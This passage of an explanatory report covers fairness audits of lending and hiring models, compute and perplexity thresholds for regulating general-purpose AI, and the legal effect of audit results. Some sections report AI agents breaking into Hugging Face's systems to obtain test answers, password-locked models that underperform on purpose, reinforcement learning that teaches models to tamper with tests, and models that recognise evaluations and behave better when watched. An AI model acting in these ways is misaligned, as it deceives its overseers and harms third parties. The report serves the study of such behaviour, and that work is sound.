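3. The developer discards candidates that lose too much performance and compares the impact ratios of the rest. It also checks that a candidate that helps women does not create a new disparity for another group, such as older applicants.
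4. The developer tests the chosen candidate on people whose data played no part in the earlier steps.
5. The developer records every candidate it tried, why it rejected each one and why it stopped searching.

The acceptable loss in step 1 can matter more than anything the developer does later. Suppose the search produces three candidates:

| | Accuracy | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Current program | 80.0% | 0.75 |
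| Candidate A | 80.1% | 0.78 |
| Candidate B | 79.2% | 0.86 |
| Candidate C | 77.6% | 0.95 |

An employer that accepts no loss would choose A, which still fails the four-fifths rule. An employer that accepts a loss of one percentage point would choose B, and one that accepts three would choose C. If the employer sets its limit on loss after seeing these results, it can pick a limit that justifies the program it already wanted.

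*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of how companies test lending models for discrimination, found that a few companies train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one within 1–2% of the required performance. Search methods varied a lot between companies, and interviewees complained that regulators had given no clear guidance on how to test for disparities.

Regulators also have not agreed on how much loss a firm must accept. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the US housing department declined to require that an alternative be "equally effective", while credit regulators have used both that phrase and "approximately equally effective". In cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies, the consumer finance regulator proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. Under the stricter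 test the Office of Legal Counsel proposed for employment, only A could help a rejected applicant, because B and C are less accurate than the current program.

### Who should have to search

Rejected applicants can rarely run such a search because they lack the training data and the money. Black and colleagues therefore argue that the law should make firms search before they use a model with a disparate impact. In court, a firm would have to show that it had made a reasonable search as part of its business-necessity defence. Regulators could also impose the duty directly, by requiring a firm to search when a bias audit finds a low ratio.

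Under Title VII, the complainant must point to a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues answer that some courts have considered alternatives when deciding whether a practice was necessary. They add that a firm would only have to make reasonable efforts, and that models are easier to compare than most business practices because developers already measure their performance.

The practical argument for a duty to search for a less discriminatory model is stronger than the legal one. Black and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that no court had addressed such a duty, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 treats business necessity and alternatives as separate questions. But a legislature could create the duty, and a developer that already trains many candidate models would often need to do little more than compare their disparities too.

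### How far a search can go

Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun treated the search as an exact optimisation problem in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). Their method applies to linear models, which add up weighted inputs to score each applicant and approve everyone above a cut-off. It looks for weights that reduce the disparity on a fixed dataset while keeping the false positive and false negative rates within set limits. For models this simple, the method may find the least discriminatory alternative and show that no other linear model would do better on the same data.

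*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) uses a deliberately absurd example to show that good results on existing data are not enough. Suppose a claimant has a lender's records of past loans and a list of its recent applicants, and proposes a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid and everyone on the new list. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new list, but it would be useless to the lender.

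A court would reject that rule at once. But a flexible machine-learning model can memorise its training data in much the same way, and no clear line separates the two. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative is likely to work on new people. One warning sign is that the alternative is much more complicated than the original model.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that the search is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method can solve every large case efficiently. But a firm only has to find a better model, which is much easier than finding the best one, so this result is a poor excuse not to search. In some of the paper's experiments, training random variations of a model reduced the disparity on new data without reducing performance.

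Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when a developer can stop training new models. The developer sets in advance the cost of training another model and the value of a smaller disparity. Suppose another model costs $200, and a lender values each percentage point off the gap in approval rates at $10,000. The lender should continue as long as it expects the next model to reduce the gap by more than 0.02 points. The method uses the results so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected gain, which the lender could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

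The lender chooses the $10,000 figure, so a lender that puts little value on closing the gap can stop early and still produce the evidence. The result also covers only one way of training models. For example, the developer of the hospital software that predicted patients' costs could have retrained it a thousand times without finding the version that predicted illness.

A regulator may also want to know whether an alternative exists before anyone has built it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test for this. The test starts from the hypothesis that no other model could improve on the firm's in fairness, or in accuracy for either group, without doing worse on another of these measures. If the data contradict this hypothesis, the regulator has evidence that the firm could do better. If they don't, the firm still can't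 claim that no alternative exists, because the dataset may be too small to reveal one.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an American company whose model helps banks and investors decide on personal loans, partly from data about borrowers' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could lead to discrimination. Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. Two people who co-wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* advised the Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship.

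In its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the white rate, and that the gap was statistically significant. Under the monitor's method, this triggered a search. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and looked closely at two candidates. Upstart judges a model by a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment, with lower scores being better:

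| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The public report leaves out the exact ratios because they are commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't compare the lost profit with the gain for Black applicants. The profit figures also assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and the monitor knew they weren't. Upstart earns fees when people accept loans, so either model would have increased Upstart's revenue while its partners bore the expected loss.

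To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor estimated the uncertainty in the existing model's score. It used the model's scores on five portions of Upstart's data to calculate a 68% chance that the average score on similar data would be within 10 points of the reported average. Upstart was willing to use a model with this much uncertainty, so the monitor thought a court could well find that an alternative within that range met Upstart's needs. Model 2 was within the range, but Model 4 was not.

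Upstart instead measured the difference between two models on each portion of the data and tested whether one was consistently better. These invented scores show how the two methods can disagree:

| Error score on portion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 970 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 975 | 994 | 1,005 | 1,016 | 1,035 | 1,005 |
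| Difference | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of 10 points, so the alternative is well within the monitor's range. But the alternative is worse on every portion, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.3 points. The alternative is therefore clearly less accurate by Upstart's method.

Upstart's method is better for telling whether one model is more accurate than another, because some portions of the data are harder for both models. But it doesn't show whether a loss of 5 points matters to a lender. The monitor's range doesn't really show this either, because its width depends on the amount of testing. Relman Colfax calculated that testing on 15 portions would shrink the range to about 5 points, leaving Model 2 barely inside it, even though lenders would need the same accuracy as before.

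A more sensible benchmark would be the loss of performance a company accepts for other reasons. Some lenders tolerate a 5% fall in a performance measure between a model's development and its results on later data. Such a lender would have trouble explaining why it rejected a less discriminatory model over a smaller fall.

The monitor found some evidence that small differences in accuracy may shrink when models are used on new loans. It trained a simplified version of the existing model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of the five portions. However, the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove from the alternative, so the comparison was not a fully independent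 test.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so it never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. The two sides still disagreed about acceptable losses when the monitorship ended in March 2024. According to the final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including searching whenever a ratio was significantly below 0.90. But it planned to use its newer search technique mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, citing operational costs.

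The monitor warned that a company that accepts no loss in measured performance will rarely adopt an alternative model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". The warning is fair because developers train the original model to do well on the same measure they use to judge the alternatives. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

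### D-hacking

A search can also turn up a model that only looks less discriminatory. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, for choosing a model because of a good result on one dataset that will not hold up on others. The name echoes p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something is statistically significant, and both can happen by accident.

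Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with a true impact ratio of 0.76. The errors in its measurements of these ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

1. A model measures 0.80 or more only if its error is at least 0.04, or 1.33 standard deviations. The chance of this is 9.1%.
2. The chance that a given model stays below 0.80 is therefore 90.9%, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.909²⁰, or about 15%.
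3. The chance that at least one model measures 0.80 or more is about 85%.

On average, the best of the 20 would have a measured ratio of about 0.82. The developer could report that figure in good faith, but the model's true ratio would still be 0.76.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. Developers usually test every candidate on the same people, and the candidates make many of the same decisions. If the test data happen to include unusually strong female applicants, all the measured ratios will tend to rise together. This makes it less likely that at least one model will pass:

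| Correlation between the models' errors | Chance that at least one of 20 measures 0.80 or more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 1 | 9% |

With a correlation of 1, testing 20 candidates is in effect testing one model. In the 9% of cases where that model passes by luck, all 20 pass, so agreement between candidates is not good evidence that they are fair.

In practice, candidate models do differ, so searching for a better one can work. If the true ratios varied around 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a model with a measured ratio of 0.82 would have a true ratio of about 0.78 on average. The developer would have found a better model, but more than two-thirds of the apparent improvement would be due to chance.

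Black, Gillis and Hall demonstrated the problem on mortgage data from Boston. They trained four kinds of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had an average gap of 20 percentage points, while the other three averaged between 9 and 11. But on one split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so a lender that reported only that split could have presented logistic regression as the best method for reducing the gap.

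### How an auditor can detect it

The simplest check is to measure the chosen model again on held-out data, from people whose data were not used in the search. A model with a true ratio of 0.76 would have a 9% chance of reaching 0.80 in the new test, however many candidates the developer had tried before. But if the developer tests another candidate on the same held-out data each time one fails, those data become part of the search.

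Confidence intervals help too. With a standard deviation of 0.03, a measured ratio of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.88. That interval is too narrow for the best of 20 models, because the developer chose that model for its high result. A standard correction for 20 tests widens the interval to 0.73 to 0.91, so the true ratio could well be below 0.80.

An auditor could be stricter and require the whole ordinary interval to be above 0.80. A model would then need a measured ratio of about 0.86, and the chance that any of the 20 would reach that by luck is about 1%. But a model with a true ratio of 0.82 would also fail about nine times in ten, so the auditor would need a larger test to avoid rejecting good models.

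To correct for the number of candidates, the auditor must know how many there were. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers document all their analyses and register their planned tests in advance. For the CV program, the employer could register the metric, the acceptable loss, the number of candidates and the test data. If it registered 20 candidates and one final test, but its logs record 300 candidates and six tests, the auditor should not trust the reported ratio. The auditor should also ask for logs from before the registration, since the employer could have run its experiments first and registered only the ones that worked.

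Black, Gillis and Hall also suggest that regulators test models on confidential data. Regulators would have to update these data regularly, because developers who repeatedly receive test results can gradually fit their models even to data they never see.

Held-out data from the population a model was trained on will not reveal a problem that appears only in a different population. In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained a logistic regression model on mortgage data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston. The gap between men and women was 8.7 percentage points on test data from the same county but 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby. A lender that plans to use a model in both places needs test data from both, and it should measure the gap again once the model is handling real applications, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

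## Using thresholds for general-purpose AI models

European and American legislators have mostly measured general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents, by how much computation went into them rather than by how dangerous they are. The harms legislators fear most include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. An auditor can calculate how often a lender turns people down, but these events are too rare for anyone to compute a rate, and experts haven't agreed on a metric for the danger.

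### How to count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

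A developer can also estimate the figure from its hardware. Suppose it ran 16,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second but averaged 40% of that. The total would be 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Which computation to count is less obvious. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The model writes 10 trillion tokens, using two operations per parameter for each token, and learns from 1 trillion of them, using six. The total is 1.16 × 10²⁵ operations with the writing and 0.96 × 10²⁵ without it, so the model crosses the European threshold of 10²⁵ only if the writing counts. The AI Act's preamble counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data, and California's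 law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but a regulator and a developer could still disagree about the details.

### What happens above the threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users.

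California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a "frontier model". New York opened a registration website in November 2026 for the large developers its law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists New York's fines and notes that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

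| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal effect | Rebuttable presumption | Definition | Definition |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
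| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In Europe, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. The two American laws require every developer of a frontier model to publish a report on the model and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

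These thresholds trigger duties and are not safe harbours, so other laws apply to models both above and below them. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that agents it had been testing carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He relied on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

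The American definitions are more rigid than the European presumption. A developer above 10²⁶ operations can't escape the definition by arguing that its model is harmless, and an official can't apply the definition to a dangerous model below that figure. Under SB 53, a state department is to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. The Commission can change the European figure without new legislation.

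### The case for and against compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a cloud company that rents out the chips could help check the estimate. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. Because training at this scale is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. At $2 an hour for each of the chips described above, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

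Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute to pick out models for closer examination, after which regulators could rely on better evidence. They did not think that compute alone should determine which precautions a developer must take.

Sara Hooker was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. As an example, she noted that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion. By the formula above, the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute to train.

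As training methods improve, any fixed threshold will let through more capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this improvement rising software efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, below even the European threshold.

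A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's ability with far fewer operations. A developer can also have a finished model reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best, which takes more computation for each answer but adds nothing to the count of training operations.

Hooker proposed thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. The index would be harder to evade, but one of the main attractions of compute was that developers could calculate it before training, and they couldn't do that for all of the index.

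### Frontier models below 10²⁶

In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures that support much of Hooker's case. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, and that some of those models had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

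If Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California's law. Their exclusion matters more than it would under an ordinary safety rule, because the law's purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a design in which companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check that evidence. A developer has no duty to disclose anything about a model outside the definition, however capable it is.

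The overestimates also weaken the claim that compute is hard to dispute. A developer knows how much compute it used, but outsiders evidently did not, so a regulator would need access to records from the developer or its cloud company.

One problem is that the 10²⁶ threshold is too high. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the American threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would address much of his objection, since few start-ups earn $500 million a year.

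Lowering the figure would help only for a while, though. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without slowing its research or using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments.

That suggests measuring the company instead of the model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting all the compute a company spends on making AI more capable. A company could not escape such a limit by training a small model efficiently if the experiments behind it counted. Deciding what counts is difficult, since a company would want to label as much of its work as possible "safety" or "product development". Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless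 work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI has proposed a metric that is closer to what a model can do. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

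1. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.
2. Their average is 1.39. This is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.
3. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which would lower the perplexity to 2.5.

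Researchers usually take this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later.

Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own scores in November. He is the company's chief scientist. The first column of figures below comes from the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others follow from it if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

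| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small steps in score accompanied very large changes in what the models could do. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear near 0.70.

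### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set another limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

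Perplexity has advantages as a threshold metric. It sums up a broad range of ability in one number, and models don't reach a perfect score on it, as they do on ordinary benchmarks. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, early enough to stop training.

OpenAI's models would soon reach a limit near 0.70. Cotra and Denain, of the AI testing organisation METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's latest internal model had reached 0.732 by November. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about 17 months at the old rate, but only two and a half at the new one.

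Comparing developers is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 90 for both. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to be in Pachocki's range, while the first would seem barely better than GPT-4. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic would look closer to any fixed limit for this reason. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

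The test text is a bigger obstacle. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code. Anthropic's best score of 0.225 therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.732. A common limit would need a common test text that no developer had seen, kept by someone other than the developers.

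### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's scores and released Anthropic's in return, but he gave three reasons why a limit should not be based on pretraining loss.

He objects first that it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks:

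| | Log-perplexity | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This is a strong objection to a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki also mentioned other measurements, and developers could agree to stop when a model reached either the perplexity limit or a limit on another measurement. A maximum index of 135 alongside the 0.89 limit would have stopped o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

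Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. A developer would want its loss to look worse, unlike the firms in the discrimination cases, which wanted their metrics to look better. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which improves its predictions. A developer could change that schedule and end up with a worse loss, while losing little of the ability the model has after reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't notice, because they pay for what the model can do, not for its pretraining loss. The capabilities index is harder to game, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to get a worse score.

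That contrast is persuasive for products but less so for unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for its best released one, and no customer would notice if the company understated the internal model's score. Kaplan proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models similar to an employee's. 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to this.

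Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises. If one of them rewards a model for passing software tests without checking how it passed them, the model may learn to tamper with the tests, and more training would strengthen that behaviour.

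OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but thinks the monitoring models will improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

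### Capability tests as thresholds

A more direct approach is to test for the dangerous ability itself. Several developers have written thresholds for dangerous abilities into their own safety policies. A typical one requires stronger safeguards once a model can give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them choose what these are, much as the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems choose their accuracy metrics.

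A model passes this kind of test if it fails at the task, and it can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Suppose it succeeds at a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success, but a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. The tester may also give the model poor instructions or leave out tools that a criminal would use. If the model refuses, the test has measured its willingness to do the task rather than its ability, and someone who gets hold of the model may be able to train the refusals away.

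Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the instructions contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. It worked less reliably when good examples were scarce, which is likely for the most dangerous tasks. A developer that reports a pass should therefore say how many attempts it allowed, which tools it provided and whether it tried further training.

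High scores can also be misleading. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If they had succeeded unnoticed, their score would have overstated how well they could do the set task, though the break-in was evidence of a dangerous ability.

Testing is also becoming harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the abilities that matter to AI research. One cause is that models may recognise a test and behave differently, either by hiding an ability or by being more careful than usual.

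In a recent example from Kaplan's post, Anthropic ran automated audits of four models for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan offered this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align. But he also noted that Fable 5.2 had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so it may have done better because it could tell it was being tested.

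Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real situations and 10% of the tests they don't recognise, but never in a test they do recognise. If the first recognises 40% of an auditor's tests and the second 80%, the first will misbehave in 6% of the tests and the second in 2%. With a threshold of 5%, only the second would pass, even though it is no safer in real use. An auditor could discover this by also checking records of real use.

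## Deciding what a pass should mean in law

Legislators and courts have to decide what legal effect an audit result has. A good result could be published on a website with no legal effect, or it could stop rejected applicants from suing.

### One tool under four rules

Suppose the employer with the CV program buys a new version, which passes 240 of 600 men (40%) and 200 of 600 women (33%). The impact ratio is 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold. But the gap is statistically significant, at 2.4 standard deviations, and 40 more women would have passed at the men's rate. The new version still marks down career breaks, and the employer has never checked whether people who have taken them do the job less well.

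To compare the time required, suppose that 1,000 employers use tools like this and that 100 of them have ratios below 0.8. An official needs one hour to check a ratio and 200 hours to investigate whether a tool is justified.

| Rule | What this employer does | What a rejected woman can still claim | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the figure | Publishes 0.83 | Discrimination, as before | 1,000 hours |
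| Investigate below 0.8 | Reports 0.83 to the agency | Discrimination, as before | 21,000 hours |
| Presume compliance above 0.8 | Keeps proof of the 0.83 | Discrimination, if she can rebut the presumption | 1,000 hours, plus court time |
| Full immunity above 0.8 | Keeps proof of the 0.83 | Nothing | 1,000 hours and few trials |

When the law requires an employer to publish its figure, as New York's does, the employer is mainly tempted to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, because the published figure could help a rejected woman in court.

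A trigger at 0.8 gives employers a reason to stop improving once they are just above it. The agency would never investigate this employer, despite the 40 missing women. The women could still sue, but they would have to find the evidence themselves.

The effect of a presumption depends on what it takes to rebut it. If a statistically significant gap is enough, the women can rebut it and the case continues as usual. If they must prove that career breaks don't predict poor work, they need performance records that only the employer holds. An employer that has never studied the question would then have a good reason not to study it.

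Immunity is the easiest rule to enforce, but it creates the worst incentive. Suppose the old version had passed 180 of the 600 women, a ratio of 0.75. The employer could pass 12 more, reach 0.80 and end the claims of every woman the program rejected, although 48 fewer women than men would still pass. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 could switch to a cheaper tool with a ratio of 0.81 at no legal risk. Immunity would also protect an employer that had told its vendor to lower mothers' scores, as long as the tool passed the test.

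### The case for a firm threshold

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, set out the standard analysis of such choices in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because officials set the limit before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone has to follow or apply it.

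Suppose it costs $5 million to work out a sound threshold for hiring tools and $500,000 to pass a law with a general standard forbidding unjustified disparities. An employer would then spend $1,000 to check itself against the threshold, or $20,000 on legal advice about the standard. The threshold saves each employer $19,000, so its extra $4.5 million cost is recovered once about 240 employers have to comply. Far more employers than that screen applicants with software, and many do it in similar ways. The case for a threshold is weaker for the most powerful general-purpose models, because few companies develop them and the feared disasters are rare and unlike each other.

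A threshold also lets employers know in advance what standard they'll be held to, which matters most to small employers that can't afford $20,000 of legal advice. And it should make rulings consistent, so that two employers with the same figures get the same result from different judges.

Ease of enforcement may matter most. The agency would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time officials for a year, to investigate all 1,000 employers under an open standard. No agency is likely to get that many officials, so most employers could ignore the standard without expecting to be investigated.

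Kaplow pointed out that a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. A hiring rule could require a significance test, make an exception for small numbers and compare rejection rates when most people pass. Each addition makes the rule more accurate, but also more expensive to write and follow.

These are strong arguments for having a fixed number, but they don't show that a firm above the number should be immune. A threshold that triggers an investigation gives just as much notice of when the agency will act, and costs little to apply to the employers above it. Immunity adds certainty that nobody will sue, but it would do so by preventing the 40 women from suing.

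### The case for an open standard

Any rule catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, as Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner explained in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). A judge applying an open standard can ask why an employer's hiring software marks down career breaks, a question the Californians who settled on the 80% threshold in 1972 couldn't have considered because nobody was selling such software. An open standard is also harder to game, because an employer that doesn't know how much disparity a judge will accept can't aim to stay just within the limit.

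Standards may even be applied more consistently than rules. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared inspections of nursing homes in Australia, where inspectors applied 31 broad standards, and the United States, where they applied hundreds of specific rules. The Australian inspectors agreed with each other more. American inspectors couldn't check every rule, so they concentrated on different ones. A single impact ratio is much simpler than an American nursing-home code, so the finding doesn't apply directly, but New York's auditors calculated even that ratio in different ways.

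Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, looks for a cheaper middle course between the EU's AI Act and no regulation at all. He proposes narrow procedural safeguards, such as good documentation and clear accountability, that build on existing areas of law, including discrimination law. Judges would still decide each case, but with records to work from. This is sensible, because a court can't assess the CV program if nobody recorded what it did, but judges may treat good records as evidence of good conduct.

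### When paperwork becomes proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying that danger. Her theory, called legal endogeneity, describes how firms can come to shape the law that is supposed to govern them:

1. Legislators pass a vague duty, such as the duty not to discriminate.
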